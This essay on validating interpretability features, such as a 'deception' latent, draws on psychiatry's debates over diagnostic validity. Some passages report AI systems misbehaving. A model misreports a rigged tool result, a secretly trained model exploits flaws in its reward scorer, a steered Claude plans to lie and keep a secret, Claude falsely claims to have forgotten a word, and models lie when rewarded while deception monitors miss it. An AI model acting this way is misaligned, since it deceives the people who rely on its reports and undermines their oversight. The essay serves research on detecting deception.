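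SAEs could still be useful if neurons were clean, because SAEs and neurons often describe different places in the model. Each neuron sits inside one layer's processing block, called an MLP, and adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B that list has 4,096 numbers, while each layer has 14,336 neurons, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more.

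A researcher can check the "deception" latent against the model's neurons, which involves no dictionary loss. The researcher finds the neurons that write along the latent's direction and the ones that respond to it, then sees whether those neurons' own descriptions involve deceit. If the neurons that write along it split cleanly into some for lies and some for secrets, the latent probably merges two concepts. Neurons also make it easy to compare a model with its fine-tuned copy, because each neuron keeps its place and doesn't need to be matched. This advantage doesn't extend to separately trained models.

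### Explanations without a dictionary

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, at most about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

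activation *x* → description → rebuilt activation x̂

Both copies learn to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², as an SAE does, but without a sparsity penalty or a fixed set of directions. Training starts from summaries written by another Claude model, to keep the descriptions readable. The finished versions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one case of possible deception, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where it misreported the tool's result, but not before. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An analysis with SAE features supported part of this account,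 because a feature for "ends with 91" was active before the model called the tool.

The method can also find things that an SAE misses. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies. The SAE and the natural language autoencoder were both trained on general text. The SAE showed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found that idea, even without access to the model's training data. So if a dictionary has no "deception" latent, that is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

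But the verbalizer began as a copy of the secretly trained model, so its own weights contained the relevant knowledge. It might have inferred the secret from a hint in the activation instead of reading it there. An SAE can't make this error, because its encoder computes only a weighted sum and a threshold. The verbalizer's descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate, and that rate did not fall during training. For example, a description may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true.

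Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the descriptions and SAE features, although it was hard to measure because the descriptions tend to be more specific. If the "deception" latent is active where the descriptions mention deceit, the sparsity penalty alone is unlikely to have produced the connection. The agreement would not show that the latent's boundary is right, or that later layers use the information, since both methods are designed only to reconstruct the activation. The methods may also share a source of error, because the language models that write the labels and the initial summaries could use the same loose definition of deception.

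Near misses again make the comparison more informative. Suppose the descriptions mention deceit in 70% of passages where the latent is active and in 5% of ordinary passages where it is inactive (made-up figures). A mention then multiplies the odds that the latent is active by 14. But if the descriptions also mention deceit in 60% of crime stories with no lies, where the latent is inactive, a mention multiplies the odds by only 1.2 within crime fiction. Most of the apparent agreement about deception would then come from the genre.

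## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

A "deception" latent might distinguish deception from near misses and reappear with every training seed, yet have no detectable effect when a researcher ablates it. She then has to decide whether the results, taken together, validate the latent. Psychiatrists have had the same problem with diagnoses for decades and still have not agreed on a solution.

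### When validators conflict

Kendler already faced conflicting evidence in 1980 when arguing that simple delusional disorder is distinct from schizophrenia. The two conditions differed in age of onset, precipitating events, earlier personality and diagnostic stability. But antipsychotics helped with both, and some of the family results also counted against separating them. Kendler concluded that the "bulk of the evidence" favored a separate disorder. Solomon (2022), in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*, points out that this amounts to adding up the evidence, although Kendler gave no weights for the different findings.

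By 1990 Kendler no longer expected most of the evidence to point one way. His example was schizotypal personality disorder, where family studies supported a narrower definition than the clinical symptoms did. He suggested that DSM committees openly discuss the values behind such choices, including how finely to divide disorders, but he didn't say how they should do this.

The committees still rely on judgment to rate the evidence from each validator and then the overall strength of all the evidence. Researchers can average several trials of one drug because the trials measure the same effect, but a family study and a drug response have no common unit. Solomon adds that the evidence may support more than one classification equally well, in which case no method of combining the evidence would identify a single correct one.

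### Four standards of validity

Three groups of researchers tried to replace the DSM's categories, and each also changed what counts as validating them.

The US National Institute of Mental Health launched the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009. Researchers who follow RDoC set diagnoses aside and group people by dimensions of behavior and biology, such as how they learn from rewards. A dimension qualifies only if there is evidence that a brain circuit or other biological system carries out the function it describes.

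The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which comes from factor analysis of symptoms, groups the symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety disorder under a broad dimension called internalizing. The main test of a dimension is how well it accounts for the correlations among symptoms, and evidence from outside the symptoms comes later.

In the symptom network approach, which Borsboom developed, depression has no hidden common cause. Poor sleep causes fatigue, fatigue worsens mood, and low mood disturbs sleep. If the links are strong enough, the symptoms can keep one another going after the stress that started them has ended.

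| Approach | What depression is | What would validate it |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | A syndrome with listed symptoms | Validators such as course and response to treatment |
| RDoC | Disturbances in several basic systems | Biological systems that carry out the functions |
| HiTOP | Part of a broader dimension | A good account of how symptoms vary together |
| Symptom networks | Symptoms that cause one another | Successful predictions about those causes |

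People can therefore weigh the same finding very differently. For example, no laboratory test identifies depression. Thomas Insel, who directed NIMH when it launched RDoC, said that the DSM had "0% validity" because its categories lacked a biological basis. The DSM's defenders reply that its diagnoses still help predict course and response to treatment. Supporters of symptom networks never expected depression to have a single biological cause.

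*Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* argues that these differences have created a second crisis in addition to the DSM's. The four approaches disagree about what they are classifying, which evidence counts and what "valid" means, so each can be valid only by its own standard. For example, critics of HiTOP argued in 2021 that nobody could falsify it and that a good statistical fit didn't make it valid. Its supporters answered that they test hypotheses by checking how well those hypotheses fit the data, but neither side explained what it meant by validity.

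Zautra notes, though, that HiTOP and RDoC both return to some of Robins and Guze's validators, such as prognosis and response to treatment. He recommends that each group keep its own standard, criticize the others and help develop shared measures of usefulness. Those measures could show which system best predicts recovery, but they couldn't establish whether any of that system's categories are real.

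Similarly, interpretability researchers judge SAEs, neurons and natural language autoencoders by different scores, each suited to the method it was designed for. Comparing them on a shared task, such as predicting which of a model's replies are false, would be fairer.

### Real, useful or provisional

In 2010 Steven Hyman, a former director of NIMH, warned that psychiatrists had come to treat the DSM's categories as real entities. The categories were meant as working definitions, but funders, journals and drug regulators came to expect them. Researchers then recruited patients by those definitions, which made it hard to discover that a different grouping would work better. Someone who studies only passages that activate the "deception" latent has the same problem, because she never sees the lies it misses.

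One response is to stop claiming that diagnoses are real. In *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, Kendler points out that psychiatrists have abandoned many diagnoses they once believed in, so the current ones are unlikely to be final. In 2022 he made a case for instrumentalism, the view that a diagnosis is a tool and should be judged by whether it predicts what people need it to predict.

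The psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues in *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy* that instrumentalism about diagnoses doesn't rescue the DSM. If the manual claims only that some unknown processes produce recognizable groups of symptoms that differ on the validators, it says almost nothing about hidden entities, and instrumentalists and realists have little to disagree about. But if it claims that each diagnosis corresponds to a separate unit, the evidence from symptoms, genes and brains is against it. DSM-5-TR itself says it does not assume that its categories have absolute boundaries.

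Aftab compares histrionic personality disorder with quarks. An instrumentalist about quarks is being cautious about a theory that fits the observations extremely well. The idea of separate personality disorders fits the observations badly, although clinicians may still find the categories useful, much as engineers use Newton's physics. The objection is persuasive and also applies to latents. If a "deception" latent is supposed to find deception, calling it only a tool doesn't excuse its being inactive on phishing emails.

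Another response is to keep revising. Kendler borrowed a model of revision from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. People began with their own sense of hot and cold, built crude instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used those to correct their senses and build better instruments. Each edition of the DSM similarly starts from the previous one. But revision is progress only if it reduces errors, and Solomon finds that fifty years of research improved the categories without bringing them steadily closer to a single classification. A researcher who changes a feature's label from "deception" to "lying" to "spoken lies" can check for progress directly by testing whether each label predicts the feature's activity on new text better than the last.

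The philosopher Kathryn Tabb describes a more radical group, who would stop trying to validate diagnoses. Her paper *Psychiatric Progress and the Assumption* questions the belief that criteria which sort patients for treatment will also sort them into groups whose biology researchers can explain. If that belief is wrong, studying more people with the same diagnosis may never reveal a mechanism. Some researchers therefore look directly for genetic variants and brain circuits, while others study single symptoms or patients' own experiences. RDoC partly follows this approach by leaving diagnoses out of study design.

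Interpretability researchers could likewise trace how a model produces a false statement without labeling any latents, which would avoid the damage a bad label can do. But to claim that the same mechanism produces two false statements, they would still need a reason to group the statements together, so the problem of categories would come back.

### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association's roadmap of January 2026 favors revision. The next DSM will be an online "living document" that is easier to update, with no strict timeline for its release (WBHM, 2026). The association plans to rename it the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. The proposed model has four parts: diagnoses, the patient's circumstances, biological factors, and features that occur across several disorders (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The 17-member committee wants the new system to address comorbidity (Psychiatric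 News, 2026).

The biological candidates include genetic risk scores, types of depression linked to inflammation, and "biotypes" of psychosis, which group patients by biological measures instead of by diagnosis. A March 2026 article in Psychiatric Times stresses that such measures must meet rigorous criteria to be included.

A July 2026 critique in Psychiatric Times argues that the plans still don't put validity first, and that scientific experts should base definitions on research instead of consensus. That would be a reasonable way to choose the evidence, but the experts would still have to decide what to do when family studies and symptoms support different definitions.

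### Two rules for combining results

Kendler's "bulk of the evidence" is a weighted sum, in which strong results can make up for weak ones. Mechanistic Validity, the framework for judging claims about networks, instead bases its verdict on the weakest result alone. By that rule, Kendler could not have separated simple delusional disorder from schizophrenia, because response to treatment didn't distinguish them.

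The rules can also rank two latents in opposite orders. These scores out of 10 are made up:

| Test | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Label tested on near misses | 9 | 6 |
| Return with new seeds | 9 | 6 |
| Gain over null models | 9 | 6 |
| Effect of ablation | 2 | 6 |
| Agreement with another method | 9 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7.6** | **6.0** |
| **Lowest score** | **2** | **6** |

Latent A ranks above latent B if the tests are weighted equally, but below it if each latent is judged by its lowest score. With a pass mark of 5, latent A fails altogether.

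The right rule depends on how the tests relate to the claim. "The model uses a deception feature" is true only if the latent tracks deception and the model uses the latent's direction. If the first condition has a 95% chance of being true and the second has a 20% chance, the chance that both are true is at most 20%. More evidence that the latent tracks deception can't make up for weak evidence that the model uses it, so the verdict on this claim should depend on the less certain condition.

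Results from different tests of the *same* condition should be combined. If one test of whether the latent tracks deception multiplies the odds by 4 and an independent test halves them, together they double the odds. A verdict based only on the weaker result would go against the label, even though the combined evidence supports it.

A sensible procedure therefore combines both rules. The researcher lists the conditions her claim requires, adds up the evidence for each, and treats the claim as only as well supported as its weakest condition. Latent A then fails as a feature that the model uses. It could still pass as a way to find passages about deception, because that claim doesn't depend on the ablation result.

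Judging a feature by its weakest test becomes harsher as researchers run more tests. If a real feature has a 10% chance of failing each test by bad luck, it has a 52% chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests. Averaging can be too lenient, because leaving out a test can raise the score. If nobody had ablated latent A, its average would have been 9.0 instead of 7.6. The record should show which tests are missing, and a claim that depends on a missing test remains unsupported.

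### The Golden Gate Bridge and deception

Two latents from the same work show how uneven a real record can be. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. From the largest dictionary, they studied the Golden Gate Bridge latent closely and also listed one described as "people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". The table shows what they reported at the time.

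| Test | Golden Gate Bridge | Deceiving others |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the active passages? | Yes, at high activations, in a sample of about 1,000 | A description and examples, with no score |
| Is it active on passages that should activate it? | Yes, in a small check in several languages | Not tested |
| Is it inactive on near misses? | Partly: weakly active on similar bridges and landmarks | Not tested |
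| Does it return with a new seed? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does it beat null models? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does ablation have the expected effect? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does steering have the expected effect? | Yes, at 10 times its highest ordinary value | Not tested |
| Does it beat a simple probe? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does another model have it? | Not tested | Not tested |

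The tests missing for the bridge latent aren't equally important. On the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary, in every language shown. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Nothing in a model with scrambled weights should connect a photograph with a sentence in Greek, so a comparison with such a model would probably add little. Training another dictionary from a new seed matters more, because it might separate the bridge from other landmarks differently.

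The steering result is striking because general damage to the model would be unlikely to make Claude say that it was the bridge. But the steering set the latent to ten times its highest ordinary value, which limits what the result shows about the latent's normal range. Templeton and colleagues ablated latents for other prompts, such as one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, but did not report ablating the bridge latent.

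The deception latent has much less support. The closest steering experiment used a different latent, for secrecy. With that latent set to 5 times its highest ordinary value, Claude used a scratchpad to plan how to lie to the user and keep a secret. This makes the "deception" label harder to confirm. If raising the secrecy latent produces lies, then lies produced by raising the deception latent wouldn't show whether it represents deception or secrecy.

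In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had forgotten the word, which a model of this kind can't do. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Raising this latent to twice its highest ordinary value made Claude reveal the word and say that it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for honesty also produced an accurate answer. These results came from a single prompt, and neither latent had a label about deception.

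Templeton and colleagues distinguished knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and said they hadn't shown that any of these latents was useful for safety. They had also trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. Later evidence supports their caution. In 2025 Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues tested models in situations that rewarded lying. They found that latents automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active when the models lied, and that steering with more than 100 of them didn't stop the lying.

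On this evidence, the bridge label is accurate for strong activations, and the feature's direction can change what the model writes. The label "deceiving others" is a hypothesis about one latent.

### SAE features as a class

Mechanistic Validity also rates SAE features in general, placing most at "proposed", its lowest level, and the best close to the next level, "causally suggestive". The main gaps it identifies concern whether another training run or method finds the same features, and whether another label would fit them equally well.

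Its account marks several kinds of evidence as "not tested". That is too strong for at least five of them, in some cases because of work that is older than the verdict:

| Marked "not tested" | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Is a latent inactive on near misses? | Yes, for a few latents that Templeton and colleagues examined |
| Does ablation affect only the intended task? | Patel and colleagues tried to show this for uncertainty and error, with incomplete results |
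| Does steering leave other behavior alone? | Wu and colleagues also scored fluency and instruction following, and most latents steered poorly |
| Do features persist when conditions change? | With different training text, 26 to 59% of latents matched in two embedding models |
| Do features appear in other models? | Ognev and colleagues found that labels carried over better than effects |

The 2024 paper that described the bridge latent also reported near-miss tests. One latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was also active when code divided by zero, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a label. Another latent was active on the name of a function that added numbers, but not when the same name belonged to a function that multiplied them. Few latents have been tested this carefully,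 but these examples show that such tests are feasible.

Mechanistic Validity also misstates the steering results. It says that the bridge latent gives clear results at 5 times its typical activation and incoherent ones at 10 times or more. But Templeton and colleagues got their best-known result at 10 times the maximum activation, and typically saw nonsense only at extreme values such as 100 times the maximum.

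These corrections replace "not tested" with "tested, with mixed results", which doesn't raise the general verdict much. The larger problem is giving one verdict to the whole class, because some latents reappear with nearly every seed and others with almost none. The class verdict is a reasonable starting estimate for an unexamined latent, but it should count for little once that latent has its own results.

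### Matching the evidence to the use

The same record can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, use this idea to explain why some studies of SAEs succeed and others fail. SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering toward concepts that researchers already know, but they do better when researchers are still looking for the concept. DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on known concepts.

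In one success, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how much readers engaged, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than older ways of finding topics or asking a language model directly. In another study, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which suggested that it had already planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the latent.

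Peng, Movva and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The SAE's code can't contain more information about a text than the original activation does, so a probe trained on the activation has an advantage when labeled examples are available. But researchers can't use a probe to find a concept that nobody thought to label. Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery, because researchers can check each finding afterwards. A latent that is active on only 40% of the headlines that fit its label may still lead a researcher to a real pattern, which she can confirm by having people read the headlines. A monitor built on the same latent would miss 60% of the cases.

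This explanation fits the results well, but it was proposed after they were known. Natural language autoencoders are also now an alternative to SAEs for discovery, and they did better in the test with a secretly trained model.

Discovery is also limited because the dictionary may have no latent for a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million latents were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept generally had an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. Failing to find a latent for a rarer concept is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

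| Use | Evidence it needs | Evidence it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering unknown concepts | A check of each finding on new data | High sensitivity, a match in every run, ablation |
| Monitoring a model | Rates of missed cases and false alarms in the model's own conversations, and a comparison with a probe | Proof that the model uses the direction |
| Claiming to know a mechanism | Null models, new runs, ablation at ordinary levels, and the weights that add and respond to the direction | Better detection than a probe |

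The bridge latent has already proved useful for discovery, because it showed that Claude connects descriptions of the bridge in many languages with pictures of it. Someone who wants to monitor mentions of the bridge should first try a word search. The evidence doesn't support a claim about mechanism, since nobody reported which weights add the direction or respond to it.

The deception latent is a reasonable lead for discovery. A researcher could check by hand the passages in a model's conversations where it is active. It isn't ready for monitoring until someone has measured its error rates on that model's own false statements, and DeLeeuw's results suggest it would miss many of them. A probe that detected more of those statements would be the better monitor, even if nobody knew whether the model used the probe's direction.

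### Is psychiatry a poor model?

Psychiatrists have applied these standards for more than fifty years and validated few diagnoses, which may be a reason to doubt that other fields should copy them. Tsou lists only schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, intellectual disability and neurocognitive disorders as well supported. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* adds that other branches of medicine use the same kinds of evidence but rarely use the term "validators".

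But a low pass rate doesn't show that a test is bad. According to the July critique in Psychiatric Times, the Research Diagnostic Criteria of the 1970s, a forerunner of DSM-III, identified 14 valid diagnoses. DSM-III had 265 categories, added much faster than anyone could validate them, and later studies of families, genes and treatment showed that many of their boundaries were doubtful. A test that all 265 passed would have hidden these weak boundaries. A dictionary with 34 million latents, most of them never active in a large sample of text, also needs a test that many candidates can fail.

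The objection is partly right, though. Robins and Guze's method had no clear rule for rejecting a diagnosis, and committees could decide after seeing the evidence which validators mattered most. Interpretability researchers would do better to use psychiatry's kinds of evidence but not its way of reaching a verdict. Before testing a claim about a latent, they can write down which conditions the claim must meet and what result would make them abandon it.

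Interpretability researchers have tools that psychiatrists lacked, such as ablation and scrambled models. If few features pass even with these tools, the limits of psychiatric research will be a poor explanation for the failures, and researchers will have more reason to suspect the features or the method that found them.
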